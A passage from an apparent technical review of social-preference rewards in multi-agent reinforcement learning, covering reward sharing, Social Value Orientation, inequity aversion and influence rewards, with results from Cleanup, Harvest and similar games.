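A higher weight on other agents' rewards adds noise, which makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions led to a reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If the rewards of five agents have equal variance and are independent, and each agent gives weight η to the rewards of the other four, the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + 4η² times that of the agent's own reward. This is twice the variance at η = 0.5 and five times at η = 1. A higher weight also strengthens the signal from actions that do help others, so the best weight balances that signal against the noise.

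In the related lazy agent problem, every agent receives the group's reward, so one that does nothing useful receives as much as one that works. While the others are doing well, it has little pressure to learn anything better.

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the weight directly. Their agents exchange shares of their rewards, and the resulting ratio of weights is the same quantity as η. The table gives average returns and standard deviations for three of their nine games. In Gift Refinement, agents can give one another tokens, which become more valuable when given away.

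| η | Cleanup | Harvest (open map) | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 | 105 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 | 184 ± 27 |
| 0.5 | 1780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 | 299 ± 25 |
| 0.75 | 1310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 | 342 ± 65 |
| 1 | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 | 505 ± 18 |

In Cleanup, returns were highest at η = 0.5, and full sharing produced little more than half as much. Guo and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment when agents keep some individual incentive. In the other two games, returns kept rising up to η = 1. A small weight had almost no effect in Harvest but a large one in Cleanup, where one agent's cleaning can feed several others. No single value of η suits every game, so a weight tuned on one may fail on another.

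### Aiming for a ratio

Psychologists use the term Social Value Orientation (SVO) for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle on a graph with the person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. An angle of 0° means caring only about oneself, 45° means wanting equal rewards, and 90° means wanting everything to go to the others. People with angles between about 22° and 57° are classed as prosocial, and people with larger angles as altruistic.

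McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward. At each step an agent compares the angle it observes with its own target angle, and pays a penalty for the difference:

θ = arctan(average reward of others / own reward)

uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ|

Unlike a weighted sum of rewards, the angle depends only on their ratio, so it is the same whether everyone gets one apple or a hundred. An agent with a target of 45° receives no penalty in a group where everyone is equally poor.

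McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with clearly separated patches of apples. All agents in a uniform population had the same target angle, while the angles in a mixed population were spread around an average, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table gives average collective return, with equality in brackets.

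| Population | Average angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 (0.90) | 0 (0.34) |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 (0.94) | 2 (0.40) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1168 (0.76) | 1939 (0.87) |

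The uniform altruists had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch and by far the lowest equality. Each agent was trained to favour the others' reward, so most left the apples for others and a few specialised in eating them. McKee and colleagues call this a variant of the lazy agent problem, in which agents neglect earning reward for themselves. Collective return does not show this, so they also compared median returns, which were higher in the mixed populations than in the uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

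They conclude that diversity helps, but the design doesn't fully separate diversity from the average angle. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the large advantage of the mixed 75° populations in Cleanup could come from agents giving some weight to their own reward rather than from differences between agents. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. A later result gives some support to their conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained uniform groups at five angles in their own version of Cleanup, and returns kept rising with the angle, from 51 at 45° to 1060 at 67.5° and 1411 at 90°. None of the lower angles they tested did better than 90°, though they did not test 75° either.

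The angles did affect behaviour. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher angles were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents, and cleaned more of the river. They were also more likely to go and clean while apples were still in view, instead of waiting until the orchard was empty.

### Mixed populations as training partners

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the angle but returns to a weighted sum, rᵢ cos θ plus the average reward of the others times sin θ. With two players, this is equivalent to weighting the other player's reward by tan θ. The paper's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one above, so the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to about 14° and 34°.

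Agents were trained at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, two angles well below both thresholds and two well above. In this version of the game, players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines the payoff when they meet. Agents with higher angles cooperated more, and none learned to base its choice on what its partner did, as the one-shot calculation predicts for weights this far from the thresholds.

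Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new agent to maximize its own reward against them, hoping that varied partners would prepare it for unfamiliar ones. In Stag Hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone, since defection always yields more reward against partners that never respond.

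With unfamiliar partners, newcomers trained with the varied agents scored slightly higher in Stag Hunt than those trained with selfish agents (0.876 against 0.856 on a scale from 0 to 1). They scored lower in Chicken (0.696 against 0.745) and in the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 against 0.777). Each condition had three training runs, so the Stag Hunt result is weak support for using mixed populations to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

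*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) applies SVO without any training on rewards. Language models play a resource-sharing game, and each receives a description of SVO and an angle to act out. Players with selfish angles were far more likely than those with prosocial angles to propose trades in which they asked for more than they offered. Because the angle is an instruction, the result is evidence about role-playing, not about what agents learn from a weighted reward.

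### The single item of food

One item of food is worth 1 to whichever agent eats it, so the giver gets 1 from eating it and η, the weight on the other agent's reward, from passing it. The giver passes the food only if η is above 1, and eats it at 0.85, the value that worked best for Jaques and colleagues.

Unlike the coupled giver, the weighted giver makes the same choice whether its partner is at −0.6, close to starving at −0.95, or already at its set point. It never passes food if η is below 1, and if η is above 1 and more food keeps arriving, it passes every item and eventually starves.

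An agent with a target angle behaves differently because it considers how much each agent has eaten. Suppose it calculates the angle from the items eaten so far, and the giver has eaten one and the partner none. If the giver eats the next item, the count becomes 2 to 0, an angle of 0°. If it passes the item, the count becomes 1 to 1, an angle of 45°. A giver with a target of 45° therefore passes if the penalty for being 45° off target is greater than the reward of 1 for eating. When another item arrives, eating would put the giver about 18° below its target and passing about 18° above. The penalties are equal, so the giver eats to get the reward, even if the partner is still much hungrier.

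## Inequity aversion, or penalties for unequal income

A weighted sum of rewards can leave some agents with nothing, because it counts an apple the same whoever eats it. An inequity-averse agent loses reward whenever its income differs from other agents' income. The idea comes from economics, where Fehr and Schmidt proposed it in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain why people behave selfishly in some experiments and fairly in others. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to put into a common pot, and each contribution raises the group's total but returns less to the contributor than it costs. Across a dozen experiments with 1,042 subjects, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. But when subjects in another experiment could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed the full amount. Purely selfish players would contribute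 nothing in either version, because they wouldn't pay to punish anyone.

### Envy and guilt as two penalties

Fehr and Schmidt's explanation is that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If xᵢ is player i's payoff in a game with N players, its utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players. The first penalty, disadvantageous inequity aversion, applies when others earn more and has strength α. The second, advantageous inequity aversion, applies when others earn less and has strength β. Informally, α measures envy and β measures guilt. Each player compares only itself with the others, so inequality among the others doesn't matter to it.

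Fehr and Schmidt assume that the weight on envy, α, is at least as large as the weight on guilt, β, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the player behind. At β = 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. With α = 4, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the payoff of the player ahead by 1.25 dollars.

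With two players, the formula reduces to a weight on the other player's payoff that depends on who is ahead. A player who is ahead has utility (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ, equivalent to a weight of η = β/(1 − β), which makes the player generous. When behind, the same player has utility (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ, equivalent to a weight of −α/(1 + α), which makes the player spiteful.

### The prisoner's dilemma with guilt and envy

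With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse agent faces these values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 > 5 − 5β, which means β > 0.4. This is equivalent to the threshold of η = 2/3 from the previous section, since 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Against a defector, the agent gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, whatever its β, because β penalizes only being ahead and an exploited cooperator is behind.

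Guilt (β) above 0.4 therefore turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each agent does best by matching its partner's action, whereas a moderate reward weight turned it into Chicken. Envy (α) makes cooperation riskier. An agent with β = 0.6 and no envy should cooperate if it estimates that its partner will cooperate with a probability above 1/2. If α is 1, the threshold rises to 6/7.

When the agents choose at the same time, mutual cooperation is stable only if both have enough guilt. If they choose in turn, only the second mover does need it. A selfish first mover then gets 3 by cooperating, because the second mover cooperates in return, but only 1 by defecting.

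Envy helps cooperation once players can punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a single player can sustain full contributions from an otherwise selfish group if it feels enough guilt to contribute and enough envy to punish anyone who doesn't. The punisher must also give up less than α/((N − 1)(1 + α)) for each unit it takes from another player. For five players and an envy weight of α = 5, that limit is about 0.21. A player using the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest gives up only 0.02 per unit, well below the limit. However, the proof concerns a game with one round of contributions and one of punishment, so it doesn't carry over directly to these grid games.

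### From payoffs to running income

In a game of a thousand steps, comparing rewards one step at a time gives misleading results. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples, one on even steps and the other on odd steps. Their total incomes are equal, but on every step one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If the first agent eats on even steps and the second never eats, their rewards differ on only half the steps, so the fair arrangement looks twice as unequal as the unfair one.

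Hughes and colleagues solve this by comparing smoothed reward traces, which work like a fading memory of income. Agent j's trace at step t is

eⱼᵗ = γλeⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the memory fades. The agent's reward is then Fehr and Schmidt's utility with its extrinsic reward as the payoff and traces in the two penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

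*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 for the same method, so a trace keeps 89.1% of its value each step. An apple counts as 1 when an agent eats it, 0.5 after six steps and 0.1 after twenty. At this rate, the traces of the two agents that take turns differ by about 0.5 at any moment. If only one of them eats, the average difference is about 4.6.

Because the penalty applies on every step until the gap closes, the strengths are not on the same scale as Fehr and Schmidt's. With the values above, if nobody closes a gap of one apple, a guilty agent's penalties add up to 8.5β after discounting. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which gives a total of about 0.42. At β = 0.12 the total reaches 1, and an agent that is level with the others no longer gains anything by eating an apple. Fehr and Schmidt ruled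 out the equivalent in their model, a person willing to throw a dollar away.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with guilt or envy and compared them with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm. Guilt worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples than selfish agents, without relying on fines. Guilt helped only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are quite easy to exploit. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup.

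In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. A single envious agent among five brought a much larger improvement. It fined the others for over-harvesting, and the group learned to leave enough apples for the orchard to regrow.

A fine immediately removes the target's lead by lowering its trace by 50. At the decay rate above, this effect takes about 34 steps to shrink to the size of one apple. In Harvest, the agents furthest ahead are those that have recently picked apples the fastest, so an envious agent's fines tend to fall on over-harvesters while they are over-harvesting.

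The group ate many more apples, but fines from the policing used up a large part of the gain in collective return. Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also waste a great deal on punishment.

### Delaying the penalty

Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion works mainly by helping agents assign credit over time. An agent that strips a patch of apples discounts most of the later harm, but it receives a guilt penalty within a few steps of earning more than the others. Envy works less directly because it penalizes the agents that are behind. It affects the over-harvester only when one of them fines it, but the fine also comes soon after the over-harvesting.

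To test this, they delayed the penalty until some time after the inequality that caused it. In Cleanup they delayed guilt and measured collective return, and in Harvest they delayed envy and measured how many apples the group ate. The delay removed the benefit of guilt, and envious agents policed effectively only when the penalty coincided with over-consumption.

If agents cooperated only because unequal outcomes lowered their total reward, delaying the penalty should have mattered less. The result is good evidence that the penalty's timing matters, but weaker evidence that the penalty stands in for the distant harm, because learning agents have trouble learning from any reward that arrives long after the action that earned it.

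### Why guilt suits Cleanup and envy suits Harvest

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference between the games with a Schelling diagram of short-term payoffs. Over a short period, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns more, d, however many others cooperate. Let s be the share of a large group that cooperates. A defector is then ahead of a share s of the group by d − c, and guilt reduces its payoff to

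d − β(d − c)s

Cooperators never earn more than other agents, so guilt leaves their payoff at c. Because the penalty on defectors grows with s, guilt can sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate, but it does not help a lone cooperator.

Envy has the opposite pattern. Cooperators are behind defectors and lose α(d − c)(1 − s), but they also fine the defectors. If a defector's loss from fines is k(d − c)(1 − s), with k greater than α, the two payoffs are

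cooperator: c − α(d − c)(1 − s)

defector: d − k(d − c)(1 − s)

Cooperating now gives a higher reward when (k − α)(1 − s) > 1, a condition that is easiest to meet when few agents cooperate. If k − α = 2, for example, cooperators do better as long as fewer than half the group cooperates.

The effect of guilt or envy therefore depends on what agents learn first. In Cleanup, several agents learn to clean early on, so there is already some cooperation for guilt to preserve. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, and from there only envy makes cooperation worthwhile.

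The guilt half of this argument needs a stronger penalty than Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They require only that β be positive, but a defector's payoff falls below c only if βs is greater than 1, so β must exceed 1. Traces raise the penalty's effective strength, since at a steady income and λ = 0.9 a trace is about nine times the income per step. But this gives a β of 0.05 an effective value of only 0.46, and λ would have to be above about 0.96 for that value to exceed 1.

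Another part of their explanation probably matters more in Cleanup. Cleaning makes apples grow for others, so a guilty agent that cleans reduces its lead both by eating less and by helping the others eat more. The short-term diagram doesn't show this. In Harvest, an agent's lead depends on which apples are nearby, and this changes so quickly that guilt is a noisy signal of when to hold back. Fines can teach an agent not to over-harvest in Harvest, but in Cleanup an agent fined in the apple field has no particular reason to go and clean the river.

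The envy half of the argument assumes that fines fall mostly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents may end up cooperating while avoiding the agent that fines, and that envious agents don't fine each other, to avoid retaliation. Both ideas seem plausible for Harvest, but the argument explains results they already had. It would be more convincing if it predicted the outcome in a third game.

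### Later tests

Later experiments support parts of this account but also show that the method is sensitive to its settings. Wei and colleagues tested inequity aversion with two agents in their harder version of Cleanup. Over ten runs, the pair collected an average of about 140 apples per episode, compared with 120 for selfish agents. Equality rose from 0.34 to 0.60, but the agents did no more cleaning in total. Instead, the agent that cleaned less left more apples for the other. Both agents cleaned regularly in only two of the ten runs.

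In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had to use a weak guilt penalty because their five agents in Cleanup harvested no apples in any of the tuning runs with a strong one. They attribute this to the backward-looking trace, which makes an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat.

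They fixed this by adding an estimate of future income to each trace. They also removed the need to see other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the other agents' rewards from what they observe and do. With both changes, each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, for an average return of 270 each. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as under ordinary inequity aversion.

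This worked only when agents could see the whole map. With a 15-by-15-cell window, like the one in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, cooperation collapsed. The reward predictions stayed as accurate as before, but the estimates of future income became less accurate, and agents reacted to income gaps that didn't exist. Agents that knew the true rewards also stopped cooperating when they were given the same estimates.

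The evidence on envy in Harvest is more divided. Demir and colleagues found that inequity aversion with α = 3 and β = 0.05 improved on selfish learning in a group of ten, using a different learning algorithm and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Wei and colleagues found no benefit with two agents, which collected 430 apples compared with 490 for selfish agents, but they ran each method only once. In Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent version, the average collective return was −1,935, because agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit lowers the collective return by 51, so this average is equivalent to about 38 hits per episode, plus enough to cancel the reward from apples.

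The number of envious agents may explain much of this. Hughes and colleagues varied that number in groups of five and found that one was enough. In the later experiment, all seven agents were envious. Every fine also puts its target behind, which gives an envious target a reason to shoot back. But the two experiments also differ in group size and learning algorithm, so this explanation is a guess.

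Unequal rewards cause a different failure. Demir and colleagues gave five of their ten Harvest agents a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. An agent on the lower rate falls behind even if it picks as many apples as the others, so it receives an envy penalty even when no agent is greedy. The agents on the lower rate stopped moving and left the apples to the others. The formula gives an agent that is behind a strong incentive to eat more, so their stopping looks like a failure to learn under a heavy penalty rather than the best response to it.

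Demir and colleagues addressed this problem by rescaling each trace by the lowest and highest values that agent had reached, so that agents compare how well each is doing relative to its own past range. They also gave agents with more influence a stronger penalty, and let agents share estimates of one another's income when they meet. Both kinds of agent then harvested less and zapped less. Because all three changes were made at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rescaling.

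### The single item of food

In the example, eating brings the totals to 2 for the giver and 0 for its partner, so the giver's utility under Fehr and Schmidt's formula is 2 − 2β. Passing leaves both with 1, so the giver's utility is 1. The giver therefore passes if β is greater than 1/2. The envy term is zero in both cases because the giver never has less than its partner.

At β = 0.05 this giver would eat, but with traces it incurs the penalty repeatedly. Suppose it ate its first item on the previous step, no more food arrives, γ is 0.99 and it feels no envy. With λ = 0.9, its trace has fallen to 0.891, and eating again would raise it to 1.891. The penalty is 0.09 on the first step, but the discounted total is 0.80. Eating is still worth 0.20, so the giver eats. It would pass if β were above about 0.06.

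With a slightly longer memory (λ = 0.95), the penalties for eating add up to 1.41, more than the item is worth, so the giver passes at β = 0.05. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.92.

Adding envy at α = 5 switches the giver's choice back to eating. The reward from the giver's first item has already faded a little, so passing would put the giver behind its partner by 0.06. At λ = 0.95, the penalties for that small gap would total 4.3.

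Hughes and colleagues tested a similar choice in a game where one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button to send the uneaten ones to a second agent. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish ones, although pressing it could only reduce their extrinsic reward. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained no extrinsic reward from it.

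None of these calculations uses the partner's energy. A guilty giver with a large enough β passes the item whether its partner is full or starving. If the partner had eaten the first item and the giver none, the giver would keep the second at any α and β, even if the partner's energy were at −0.95.

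## Rewards for influencing what others do

Jaques and colleagues introduced the influence reward, which an agent receives when its action changes another agent's behaviour. The reward is meant to help agents learn to coordinate by encouraging them to affect one another's choices. It does not depend on whether the other agent ends up better or worse off, so it leads to helping only under further conditions.

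### From an action to an influence reward

The influencer, k, is the agent that receives the reward, and its partner, j, is the other agent. The calculation starts with the partner's action probabilities given what the influencer actually did, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), where sⱼ is what the partner sees.

The next step is to ask how the partner would have acted if the influencer had done something else in the same situation. The algorithm replaces aₖ with each alternative ã, computes the partner's probabilities again, and averages them according to how likely the influencer was to take each action:

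p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ)

This average describes how the partner would behave if it took no account of the influencer. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

cₖ = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ln [p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. With several partners, the influencer receives the sum of the divergences. Its total reward is its extrinsic reward times one weight plus cₖ times another.

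Suppose the influencer can move or stay still, and moves 20% of the time. Its partner can go to the orchard or clean the river, and usually goes to the orchard if the influencer moves.

| | Partner goes to orchard | Partner cleans | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer moves | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Influencer stays | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The reward for moving is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.74), or about 0.92. Moving earns more than staying because it is rarer, so the partner's response to it is further from the average. If the influencer moved half the time, both actions would earn 0.37. If it always moved, it would earn nothing, because the average would equal the actual response.

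The average reward of 0.25 is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, but the reward for a single action measures only the influencer's effect on its partner. Jaques and colleagues use the reward for single actions because an agent can learn from it which of its actions had an effect. They also tried other measures of divergence and got similar results.

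Two agents that see the same apple may both walk towards it without either influencing the other. The influence calculation excludes such correlations by keeping the partner's view and memory fixed and changing only the influencer's action.

### Access to policies, messages and learned models

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward, which differ in what the influencer must know and in how it can affect others.

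| Version | Source of influence | What computing the reward requires |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An action, on the partner's action in the same step | The partner's policy network, view and memory |
| Messages | A symbol, on the listener's action in the next step | The same access to the listener |
| Learned model | An action, on the partner's action in the next step | The influencer's own view and others' visible actions |

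In the basic version, influencers, the agents that receive the reward, choose their actions first, and the others see those choices before acting. Influence therefore runs in one direction, and influencers cannot influence one another. With five agents in total, the best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

In the message version, every agent also sends one symbol per step, which all the others receive on the next step. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Each agent has one policy for acting, which learns only from extrinsic reward, and another for choosing symbols, which also learns from influence. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol policy no extrinsic reward.

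In the third version, each agent trains a second network to predict the others' next actions from their current actions and the agent's own view. The agent can then estimate how the others would have responded to an action it didn't take, without access to their policies. Poor predictions make the reward noisy, so an agent receives the reward only for partners it can see.

This restriction may encourage agents to stay close together. Jaques and colleagues regard that as reasonable, since people also seek company, but agents can stay close without cooperating. They also describe an earlier video-game opponent that chose actions for their effect on the player's future state and tended to stay near the player.

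In all three experiments, groups with the influence reward earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than groups with a similar network but without the reward. The extra information or learning to predict others therefore does not explain the whole gain.

### Freeing a trapped partner

Jaques and colleagues also built a small test environment called Box Trapped. One agent is shut in a box, and the other can either open it or eat from an unlimited supply of apples outside. After training, selfish agents opened the box in 0% of episodes, and agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward rose sharply when the box opened.

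The result shows that the influence reward can lead an agent to help another without any access to that agent's reward. But in this environment, the main way to change the trapped agent's behaviour is to free it, so influence and help coincide. Freeing it also takes little time away from collecting apples, which are unlimited. A harder test would let the influencer shut a free agent in the box. This would also change that agent's behaviour and so earn the influencer some reward, although the influencer might lose later chances to influence the agent once it was trapped.

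### Signalling apples by moving

In one run of Cleanup, a single influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents kept wandering as they waited for apples to grow. When the influencer set off towards an apple that a nearby agent couldn't see, that agent could tell from the movement where to find food. When the influencer stayed away from the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in Harvest and compare it to the waggle dance that bees use to direct each other to food.

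The signal works because the influencer's movement is informative. If the influencer wandered all the time, its partners would have no reason to respond to its movements, and it would have little influence. It gives up little reward by standing still most of the time when there are no apples to collect.

A few selected runs show that this can happen, but they don't show how often. In Cleanup, the best setting of the basic version gave the influence reward to the influenced agents as well as the influencer. If the run with the signalling agent used that setting, its partners had a reason to react to the influencer even when reacting brought them no apples.

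### When influence benefits the other agent

The formula includes the partner's action probabilities but not its reward. Swapping the two columns of probabilities in the first table would make the influencer's movement drive its partner away from the orchard with probability 0.9, but moving would still earn the influencer 0.92. By this measure, an agent that scares others off with the fining beam can be as influential as one that leads them to food.

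Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on how heavily the designer weights influence. They argue, however, that influence through messages avoids this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and its acting policy learns only from extrinsic reward, so it should learn to respond only if responding increases that reward. A speaker therefore has to send useful information to gain influence.

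To test this, they compared how much agents were influenced with how much extrinsic reward those agents earned, across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These positive correlations fit the argument, but they could also arise because some settings make learning easier in general, so that agents both respond better to messages and collect more apples. In Harvest, the correlation also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward.

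The comparison between training methods is better evidence. For most of training, groups earned higher returns when speakers were trained for influence than when speakers with the same network were trained only on extrinsic reward. The speakers trained for influence also used symbols more consistently. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and in those steps the speaker's symbol was strongly related to the listener's next action. This is consistent with a listener that ignores most messages and responds to the few that are useful.

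However, the argument doesn't apply to the basic and learned-model versions, where influence comes from physical actions. An agent can't ignore a fine, or an apple that another agent has already eaten, the way it can ignore a symbol.

It also depends on agents meeting repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker that sends unreliable messages will lose influence over time, but this may not hold in a single encounter. Even over many encounters, messages need only be useful on average. If a listener gains an apple by following a true message and loses nothing by following a false one, it does best to follow the speaker even if most of the messages are false.

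Finally, a message can help the agent that receives it but harm everyone else. In Harvest, for example, a speaker could gain influence by directing another agent to the last apple in a patch, even though taking that apple hurts the group.

A different reward shows more directly that influence need not benefit the agent being influenced. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded each agent for actions likely to mislead others about which team it was on. The agents deceived other players and did better in the game. The other players could interpret those actions however they liked, but the teams had conflicting goals and the game reassigned players to teams at the start of every round, so a reputation for deception could not carry over.

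### Adding a direction to influence

Later work gives some support to the idea that linking agents' actions can help them cooperate. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, trained agents in a game with a shared renewable resource to directly increase the mutual information between their actions, and concluded that this promotes cooperation. They define cooperation as correlation multiplied by group performance. That index would rise even if agents became more correlated without performing better, so performance has to be judged separately. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists the influence reward among several motives that have led to cooperation in Cleanup, but cites the original experiment as its evidence.

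Agents can coordinate on the wrong goal even when they have no conflict of interest. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rescue game in which two agents share a reward of 11 if both go to target A, 7 if both go to B and 5 if both go to C, but lose 30 if one goes to A and the other to B. Methods that maximised mutual information were more likely to settle on the worse targets than the paper's proposed method, which strengthens correlations found in successful episodes and weakens those found in poor ones. When Li and colleagues trained their mutual-information estimator only on episodes where both agents chose C, it guided new agents to C.

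Li and colleagues think the influence reward is vulnerable to the same problem, but they tested only related methods, in tasks where all agents share a reward. Their result therefore supports the general objection but does not show how often the influence reward fails in a social dilemma.

One way to fix the problem is to reward only influence that helps. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, measure how far teammates' estimated returns are from their learning targets, and train an influencer to reduce that gap. They compared their method with the influence reward in two cooperative tasks, with ten runs each. In one, two agents push a heavy box to a wall together, and the average score was 147 with their method and 87 with the influence reward. In the other, both agents have to reach a room behind a door controlled by switches,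 and they succeeded 68% of the time with their method and 25% with the influence reward.

The box scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 34 and 66, so the second task gives the clearer result. The new method also included a bonus for exploring unfamiliar combinations of actions, which matters when agents rarely find reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from redefining influence.

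Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, consider the original influence reward to have limited use for encouraging cooperation, because Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much an agent's behaviour changes but not whether the change raises or lowers its return. They replace it with value influence, the difference between another agent's expected return after the influencer's action and its average expected return over the actions the influencer might have taken. This builds on a measure from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019), which also distinguishes between changing what happens to another agent and changing its expected rewards.

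In the orchard example, suppose the partner earns one apple by going to the orchard and nothing by cleaning. If the influencer's move makes the partner more likely to go there, the partner's expected reward is 0.9 apples instead of an average of 0.26, so the value influence is +0.64. If the move drives the partner away, its expected reward is 0.1 apples instead of 0.74, so the value influence is −0.64. The original influence reward is 0.92 in both cases.

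An influence reward that distinguishes help from harm does not necessarily make an agent kind. Zhou and colleagues multiply the value influence by a running balance of how the other agent has affected the influencer, so an agent that has been harmed is rewarded for doing harm in return. Their method also assumes that agents can see one another's rewards. One of the main advantages of Jaques and colleagues' original influence reward was that it did not need this assumption. For future work, they suggest a form of "empathy" in which agents simulate how their actions affect another agent's expected return.

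### The single item of food

In the example of the two hungry agents, the partner has no actions to choose from, so it does the same thing with probability 1 whether the giver eats or passes. The divergence is therefore ln(1/1) = 0 in both cases. Eating earns the giver 1 and passing earns it nothing, so the giver eats whatever the weight on influence. Receiving the item would raise the partner's energy, but the influence reward does not depend on that.

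The choice is different if food lets the partner move again, as in Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field. Suppose the partner is at −0.75, below the −0.7 threshold for movement, and one item of food raises it to −0.65. Assume the partner always moves after receiving the item and always waits otherwise, and the giver passes with probability q. Passing then earns an influence reward of −ln q, and eating earns −ln(1 − q).

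A giver that passes 10% of the time gets 2.30 for passing and 0.11 for eating. With a weight of 1 on influence, passing is clearly better than eating, which brings a total of 1.11. But as the giver passes more often, passing becomes less surprising and earns less. The two options become equal at

q = 1 / (1 + e^(1/b))

where b is the weight on influence. At b = 1, the giver passes about 27% of the time. However large b is, it never passes more than half the time, because refusing food also determines what the partner does next.

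Passing has another advantage in a longer episode, because a partner that can move offers more opportunities for influence later. This may help explain why agents opened the box so reliably in Box Trapped. An agent also has many chances to open the box in each episode, so even a modest probability of opening it at each step would free the partner in most episodes.

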